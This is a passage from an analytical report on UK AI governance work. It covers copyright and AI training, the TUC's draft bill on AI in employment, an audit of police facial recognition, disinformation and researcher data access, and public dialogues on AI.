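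Glenster and colleagues wanted copyright in AI output to belong only to human authors, with guidance on how much creative effort a person must contribute. Writing a prompt would probably not be enough. UK law complicates this, because the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 also covers "computer-generated" works and treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author. They went further by asking for guidance on recognising and compensating artists whose names people put into prompts. They acknowledged that copyright does not protect a style. Paying artists for imitation would therefore probably require a new right, which guidance alone could not create.

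Performers' existing rights cover recordings of particular performances, but a model can build a synthetic voice from many sources without copying any one of them. As a first step, the report recommended that the UK ratify the Beijing Treaty on Audiovisual Performances, which it had signed in 2013 but not implemented.

The Minderoo Centre responded to the consultation with *Written Evidence*, which complemented the report and drew on a workshop the Centre held on the day the report came out. More than 20 people from the creative industries and academia took part. The Centre's description of the workshop does not mention any AI developers, whose objections would have been a useful test of the proposals.

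### The case for an exception

Supporters of an exception argue that the most capable models need billions of inputs, and that no company could negotiate with the owner of every web page and photograph. They can also point out that copyright protects how a person expresses something, not the facts in it, and that models learn general patterns from the works. Many technology companies told the government that exceptions would support innovation, and other respondents saw benefits for universities and scientists.

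Competition between countries strengthens their case. In the United States, the EU and Japan, developers can train on publicly available works without a licence under certain conditions, or can argue that they can. Stricter rules in the UK might drive them to other countries. In *Response Submitted to Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, Keller (2025) backed option 3 on behalf of the Open Future Foundation and called the EU's approach "a sensible balance". The Tony Blair Institute's *Rebooting Copyright* recommended helping creators through training, access to computing and new business models rather than through strict copyright law.

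But option 3 did not satisfy many of the people it was meant to attract. Some respondents from the AI and research sectors said it would be more restrictive than other countries' rules and so would not make the UK competitive. Glenster and Gilbert's 2023 brief also contains an argument against it, although they were not writing about copyright at that point. If the UK lacks the chips and capital to train foundation models, changing copyright law will not provide them.

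A licensing requirement protects British authors much less if developers do their copying abroad, which is a problem for the Centre too. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training during the trial because it could not show that the training had happened in the UK. Disclosure rules may therefore be more useful than the Centre's report suggests, since Parliament could apply them to any company that sells a model in the UK, regardless of where the company trained it.

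### What novelists reported

In November 2025 the Centre added evidence from one group of creators. *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (Collett, 2025), published with the Institute for the Future of Work, presents findings from Collett's research as a fellow at the Centre. She used a survey and focus groups, according to C2D3's invitation to the report's launch.

The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* gave the sample as 258 published novelists and 74 people from the industry. Newswav's *Almost half of UK novelists fear AI will replace their work entirely* broke down the second group into 32 literary agents and 42 fiction publishing professionals, and described the survey as anonymous. Among the novelists:

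- 59 per cent said they knew that developers had used their work to train language models without permission or payment
- 39 per cent said generative AI had already reduced their income
- 85 per cent expected it to reduce their future income
- 51 per cent thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely

These findings are based on novelists' own reports and expectations rather than measurements. Worried novelists may have been more willing to answer, and those whose income has fallen cannot always tell why. The 51 per cent figure shows how insecure novelists feel, but they are no better able than anyone else to predict what readers will buy.

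The 39 per cent figure is the most useful for policy, but it complicates the copyright argument because some of the lost income came from other work that novelists do to support their writing. If a company replaces a novelist who writes its advertising copy with a chatbot, the novelist loses the job whether or not the developer licensed its training data. Licensing would pay some authors for the use of their books, but it would not bring back that kind of work. The Centre's 2025 recommendation that the government study AI's effects on the creative workforce addresses this problem more directly than copyright reform does.

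In *Response to Dr Clementine Collett's report*, an open letter to authors and illustrators, Lloyd, who leads Pan Macmillan's work on AI, wrote that the company understood their fears.

### The government's position in December 2026

The consultation drew 11,520 responses, mostly from rightsholders and the creative industries, many of whom used template letters. Most respondents rejected Option 3. Meanwhile, the Lords tried to add copyright provisions to the Data (Use and Access) Bill. After a long dispute, the Lords and Commons agreed to require the government to publish reports, as Wiggin's *AI and Copyright* recounts. One of these had to be an economic impact assessment, which the Centre had asked for in February 2025.

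The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* (2026), published on 18 March, was disappointing because it only illustrated the likely costs and benefits. In the accompanying report, the government admitted that it did not know how much AI investment copyright reform would attract, or how copyright affects businesses' use of AI. Part of the Centre's 2023 argument, that legal uncertainty over copyright was one of the things holding businesses back, therefore remains unproven.

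Ministers dropped their preference for an opt-out and said they would not reform copyright until they were confident of the effects. They agreed with the Centre about human authorship and proposed to remove protection from works that a computer generates without a human author, but keep it for works people make with AI's help. The Centre wanted a legal duty of transparency, but ministers offered to develop best practice with industry. They also declined to intervene in the licensing market, although Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries* notes that they promised a working group on whether smaller creators need help with licensing.

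Progress since March has been slow. Phelan's petition for compulsory disclosure of training data, *Protect creators' rights*, gathered more than 10,000 signatures. The government replied in August by pointing to the review of best practice it had already announced. In a letter of 13 October, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), Dame Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, asked which minister was now responsible for the subject. She also asked when the government would open the consultation on digital replicas (AI imitations of a person's face or voice) that it had promised for that summer.

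The courts may act first. Getty lost most of its case against Stability AI in the High Court in 2025 and took it to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, though Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* warns against expecting a complete answer. For now, existing law still applies. According to Mondaq's summary of the government's assessment, developers who copy protected works in the UK to train a commercial model will usually need permission. The courts have yet to settle how far UK copyright law applies to models trained abroad.

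## Oversight by workers, citizens and researchers

The Centre also wants people outside government and industry to have some control over AI. Democratic oversight means that the public, its representatives and affected groups can examine a system, challenge its decisions and, if necessary, stop it. The Centre has worked on this in workplaces, policing, social media and public services. It has many ideas about who should examine AI in each of these areas, but says much less about who could stop it, except in policing.

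### The draft employment bill

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of most British unions, set up a taskforce in September 2023 to draft a law on AI at work. Robin Allen KC and Dee Masters, barristers at Cloisters chambers, wrote the draft with colleagues. Gina Neff co-chaired the advisory committee with Kate Bell of the TUC, and the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy provided the secretariat. The committee's members included union officials, researchers, MPs and techUK, the technology industry's trade body.

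The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Draft law calls for protections at work when employers use AI* (2024) described the bill as co-produced. But the TUC's *The AI Bill project* states that the bill's policy is the TUC's own, so the bill is a better guide to the kind of law the Centre will help to write than to the Centre's exact views.

The TUC's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* (2024) covers decisions that employers make about workers or jobseekers with the help of an AI system, even if a human has the final say. That would close the loophole that the official's involvement may have opened in Marta's case. Most of the duties apply to "high-risk" decisions, meaning those that could affect a person's legal rights or have a similarly significant effect. Decisions about recruitment, pay, working hours, discipline and dismissal count as high-risk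 unless the employer can prove otherwise.

An employer using AI for these decisions would have to:

- assess the risks beforehand, describing the system's logic, data and supply chain, and repeat the assessment at least every 12 months
- share the assessment with staff and discuss their concerns at least a month before starting
- consult union or other employee representatives, with a view to reaching agreement
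- keep a register of its AI systems that workers and jobseekers can read
- on request, explain a harmful decision in writing and have a competent person reconsider it

Unions could also obtain the data about their members that an employer uses in AI decisions, normally in anonymised form. Regulators would have to apply the white paper's five principles to AI at work, along with a sixth on equality. This requirement is stronger than the duty to have regard to the principles, which the Centre had opposed the year before.

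The bill prohibits emotion recognition only in high-risk decisions that could harm a worker or jobseeker. This software infers people's feelings or intentions from their faces, voices or other biometric data. The Centre's summary overstates the provision by describing it as an outright ban on the technology at work.

Apart from that prohibition, workers could delay a system but not veto it. An employer that had completed its assessment and consulted properly could go ahead even if every employee objected. An employment tribunal could award compensation and recommend changes, with more compensation if the employer culpably ignored them, but the bill would not let it order the employer to switch off the software.

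### A worked example: the rejected applicant

Owen, another invented example, applies for a job at a supermarket chain. Its software ranks applicants and rejects him because of an 18-month gap in his employment, which he spent having cancer treatment.

Under the bill, Owen could read the chain's register and learn that it uses AI in recruitment, although a new system might not appear there for three months. He would have to think of looking, because the employer would not have to tell each applicant that software was involved. The Centre's January 2023 evidence had proposed that requirement. Once he knew about the decision, Owen would have three months to request an explanation and six to request a reconsideration by someone with suitable training and the power to change the result. The employer would normally have 28 days to respond to each request, and may well have filled the job by then.

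Owen could also claim discrimination, since equality law treats cancer as a disability. At present he would first have to produce facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination, which is difficult for someone who has never seen the software. The bill would make the employer prove that there was no discrimination. An employer that had bought the system and not modified it would still have a defence if it had audited each stage of the supply chain for discrimination and put safeguards in place. Owen could then try to sue the developer, but the bill only preserves whatever claims the law already allows against other companies, so he might have nobody to claim against even if he had suffered discrimination.

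He would have had no say in the chain's choice of software either. The bill requires employers to consult their existing staff, but not jobseekers, whom recruitment software affects most.

### Employers' objections and the government's response

Employers could reasonably object that they cannot describe how a supplier trained and tested its software if the supplier treats this as a trade secret. The bill lets them omit details that are "not reasonably practicable" to provide, but this would weaken assessments of the most opaque software most. The definition of AI is also broad enough to cover fairly ordinary tools for sorting CVs or planning shifts. Ministers could exempt firms with fewer than ten employees from many of the duties, but a firm with 12 would have to rely on official guidance for lighter requirements than those for a supermarket chain.

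Linklaters, a law firm that advises large companies, wrote in May 2024 that the register and risk assessments in the TUC's bill would impose tight controls, but it did not think the bill was meant to be overly prescriptive. It also noted that the penalties were mild. An employer that breaks the EU's ban on inferring emotions at work can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the TUC's bill, it would owe the worker compensation that a tribunal considered fair, up to a limit that the drafters left blank.

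The TUC's bill never had government backing, and its main proposals have not become law. In June 2025 Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to the government's Employment Rights Bill that would have required AI risk assessments, including consultation with the people affected. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Employment Rights Bill Probing Amendments* (2025) reproduces the debate. The minister, Baroness Jones, replied that the government had left AI out of its bill because the technology was new and the options needed proper consultation. She pointed to data protection law's safeguards on automated decisions, which cover far fewer cases than the TUC's bill would.

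The institute had a seat on the TUC's advisory committee, which may partly explain why the two schemes are so similar, though it based the amendment on its own research.

### The facial recognition audit

The Centre's work on policing began with facial recognition systems that were already in use. The software compares an image of a face with a watchlist of known people. Police may use it on live camera footage, on stored images or through an officer's phone. Evani Radiya-Dixit, a visiting fellow at the Centre, developed an audit that regulators, campaigners and researchers could use to assess all three uses. She drew on legislation, court judgments, official guidance and feedback from more than 30 people and organisations.

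The scorecard has four parts, which Radiya-Dixit explained at the launch, transcribed in the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Assessing police use of facial recognition technology* (2022):

1. Law: have the police shown that they comply with human rights, equality and data protection law?
2. Reliability: how accurate is the technology, including for different ethnic groups?
3. Human decisions: do trained officers check the matches, and who is accountable if someone comes to harm?
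4. Oversight: do independent experts, civil society and affected communities scrutinise the system?

She applied it to South Wales Police's live trial of 2017 to 2019, the Metropolitan Police's live trial of 2016 to 2019, and a South Wales trial of a phone app from December 2021 to March 2022. All three failed. South Wales Police used live facial recognition at a peaceful protest, and its watchlist included people who had been arrested but never convicted. The ethics body overseeing its trials had no independent experts in human rights or data protection. The Metropolitan Police tested its software for bias but kept the results private, and it did not record the ethnicity of the people it stopped or arrested because of a match.

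The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Join calls to ban police use of facial recognition* (2022) recommends that others use the audit, adapt it to other technologies and countries, and support a ban on police use of facial recognition in public spaces.

Both forces replied in ITPro's *UK police fails ethical tests with "unlawful" facial recognition deployments*. The Metropolitan Police said it would have liked to show the researchers its latest data, and that it had run the trials to learn before launching the technology in 2020. South Wales Police said a 2020 Court of Appeal judgment against it had helped it make its use of the technology responsible and fair.

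The police had some grounds for objecting that the evidence was old. Two of the three trials had ended more than three years before the audit appeared, and the courts had already found one of them unlawful. Fraser Sampson, then the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the audit at its launch but said critics still confronted police with statistics that were four or five years old. The phone trial was recent, however, and also failed the audit.

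Accuracy had improved. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the Metropolitan Police's live system and found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups when the software reported only matches with a similarity score of at least 0.6. In *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023), the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy accepted this result but pointed out that the earlier trials had used a threshold of 0.55, at which the software would have performed worse for Black people. It also argued that accurate software can still do harm if police use it disproportionately on people of colour.

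That is correct, but it does not show that a ban is needed. Police could publish their bias tests, remove unconvicted people from watchlists and appoint better ethics committees without giving up the technology. The strongest case is for a temporary ban, lasting until somebody has the power to make police do these things. The Centre's audit lets outsiders grade a police force, but the force can ignore the result. Sampson wanted oversight bodies to have a "so-what capability", the power to intervene and if necessary halt a system.

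### Police facial recognition law in December 2026

No single law yet governs police use of facial recognition, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2025) stressed in August 2025 that data protection law already requires any use to be lawful, fair and proportionate. The ICO had just audited South Wales Police and Gwent Police, and gave high or reasonable assurance ratings to 94 per cent of what it examined in their searches of stored images (*Executive summary of the South Wales Police and Gwent Police audit report*, 2025).

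On the day the ICO published its post, the campaign group Big Brother Watch reported in *The Met's use of facial recognition is unlawful, regulator says* (2025) that the Equality and Human Rights Commission considered the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition unlawful. The Commission had permission to intervene in a court challenge by Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner whom police had wrongly stopped after a false match.

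Ministers now accept that the rules are a patchwork. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, they promised a specific law, a statutory code of practice, independent testing for bias and a new watchdog. In extreme cases the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology, which is roughly the power Sampson wanted. The Home Office's consultation response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), extends the plan to other public bodies.

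Ministers have not accepted a ban. They are paying to triple the number of live facial recognition vans, and they credit fixed cameras in Croydon with 173 arrests in about six months. The Home Office also mentions that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent from the previous year, but that comparison cannot show that the cameras caused the fall.

The new powers would remedy several of the failings that Radiya-Dixit found, though the courts, regulators and other researchers had also pressed for reform. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan but wants to know which safeguards the Act itself will contain and whether the watchdog will have enough money. When he published *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) on 17 November, the government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill that is to contain the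 law.

### Disinformation and access to platforms' data

Shaun Thompson knew that the police had stopped him, but someone who reads a false story online may never find out that it was false. Usually only the platform has data on how many other people saw it. For online misinformation, the Centre therefore emphasises oversight by researchers more than oversight by the individuals affected.

In *Written Evidence Submitted to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy* (March 2024), Glenster, Felsberger and Neff warned that generative AI could help malicious campaigns reach more people with messages better tailored to each of them. Fact-checkers lacked reliable detection tools, especially for fake audio, which often spreads through messaging services that few researchers study. But Glenster, Felsberger and Neff also thought public attention had focused too much on AI. "Cheap fakes",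 such as cropped photographs and slowed-down videos, had spread more widely and done more documented harm.

The Centre is a partner in AI4TRUST, an EU-funded project on using AI against disinformation, and its researchers helped write the project's 2023 report on how false information spreads.

Glenster and her co-authors wanted a law requiring platforms to give independent researchers secure access to data, with protection for users' privacy. Researchers could then measure the scale of a campaign, identify its targets and check whether remedies such as warning labels work. This is probably the most useful proposal in the submission, because without such data Parliament cannot tell whether deepfakes or cheap fakes deserve more of its attention. The privacy condition is essential because the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook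 users, began with an app built by a Cambridge academic.

The EU already gives approved researchers a right to some platform data. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to create a scheme for research into online safety.

The submission suggested, less convincingly, that the offence of sabotage in the National Security Act 2023 could cover foreign disinformation, because the "assets" it protects include electronic information. But a false video does not obviously damage any existing information, and the Act's offence of foreign interference seems to fit better. Stretching the law on sabotage would also be hard to reconcile with the submission's aim of protecting political speech.

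The joint committee's inquiry ended about ten weeks later, when Parliament dissolved for the general election. The Centre later gave evidence on the same subject to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The Centre's *Harmful by Design* recommends that the government look at harm across whole networks as well as in individual posts, and again calls for better access to data. It also argues that platforms' business models give them no incentive to tackle misinformation.

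To change that, the Centre recommended stricter regulation together with "creative approaches" modelled on two voluntary agreements, the Seoul Declaration on AI and the Christchurch Call. In the latter, governments and technology companies committed to removing terrorist content. The Centre evidently sees some use for voluntary agreements alongside binding law, although it was largely critical of them in its 2023 submissions on AI.

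In July 2025 the committee agreed with much of the diagnosis, concluding that the Online Safety Act was failing to protect the public from misinformation and that advertising-based business models encouraged harmful content to spread. Many witnesses had made the same argument.

### Public dialogues and public-interest technology

The Centre's other work on oversight mostly concerns existing systems. ai@cam's December 2024 policy brief, *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI*, deals with an earlier stage, when governments and researchers decide what to build. Neff and three Cambridge colleagues, who signed its foreword, argued that policy had concentrated on supplying new AI and neglected what people need from it. The alternative is often called public-interest technology, meaning technology designed around social needs rather than mainly around commercial opportunities.

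In September 2024 ai@cam, the university's AI initiative, held public dialogues in Liverpool and Cambridge about AI in health, education, energy and policing. Participants hoped that it would relieve frontline staff of paperwork and give them more time with the public. They also wanted:

- a human with the skills and authority to overrule the system
- clear accountability and a way to challenge decisions
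- a voice for affected communities during development
- independent bodies with legal powers to govern AI and counterbalance technology companies

These wishes are close to the Centre's own recommendations, and ai@cam found similar views in earlier dialogues. But a dialogue only shows what a small group thinks after discussing a subject the organisers chose, so it cannot show how many voters would accept slower or more expensive public services in return for these safeguards.

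The brief responded to the demand for independent regulation by proposing a detailed analysis of the gaps and overlaps in regulators' responsibilities. The government could then direct scarce money to the worst gaps, and companies would know which rules applied to them. Thirteen regulators had described their plans for AI by May 2024, but ai@cam noticed that few gave examples of enforcement. The analysis would cost little and help settle the Centre's disagreement with the Tony Blair Institute over a comprehensive law.

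The brief also covered public computing and data. The Centre's October 2023 brief had considered how to bring more AI chips to the UK, while this one considered who could use them. A climate scientist may need slower, more precise calculations than a developer of language models, and a small team may need a quick trial run more than a long session on the whole machine. If managers try only to keep every processor busy, newcomers will wait in long queues. ai@cam therefore wanted flexible scheduling, training for new users and engineers who could help them.

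It recommended that the government's planned National Data Library start by fixing practical obstacles to data sharing. Officials are often unsure whether the law lets them share data between departments, and NHS hospitals and surgeries store patient records in incompatible formats. Publishing more datasets without fixing these problems would help few researchers.

The brief acknowledged that public consultation has limits. Dialogues cost a lot to run, often take longer than developers are willing to wait, and produce findings that are hard to turn into technical or policy decisions. Those held late in development change little. Previous dialogues had less effect than they might have because no lasting arrangement connected them to AI developers or policymakers.

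ai@cam suggested longer-running citizens' assemblies as one way to provide that connection. An assembly could question developers and officials over months, and its members would have time to learn the subject. But it would need more than time to influence a decision. Unless ministers or public bodies had a duty to answer its recommendations, they could thank the participants and carry on as before.
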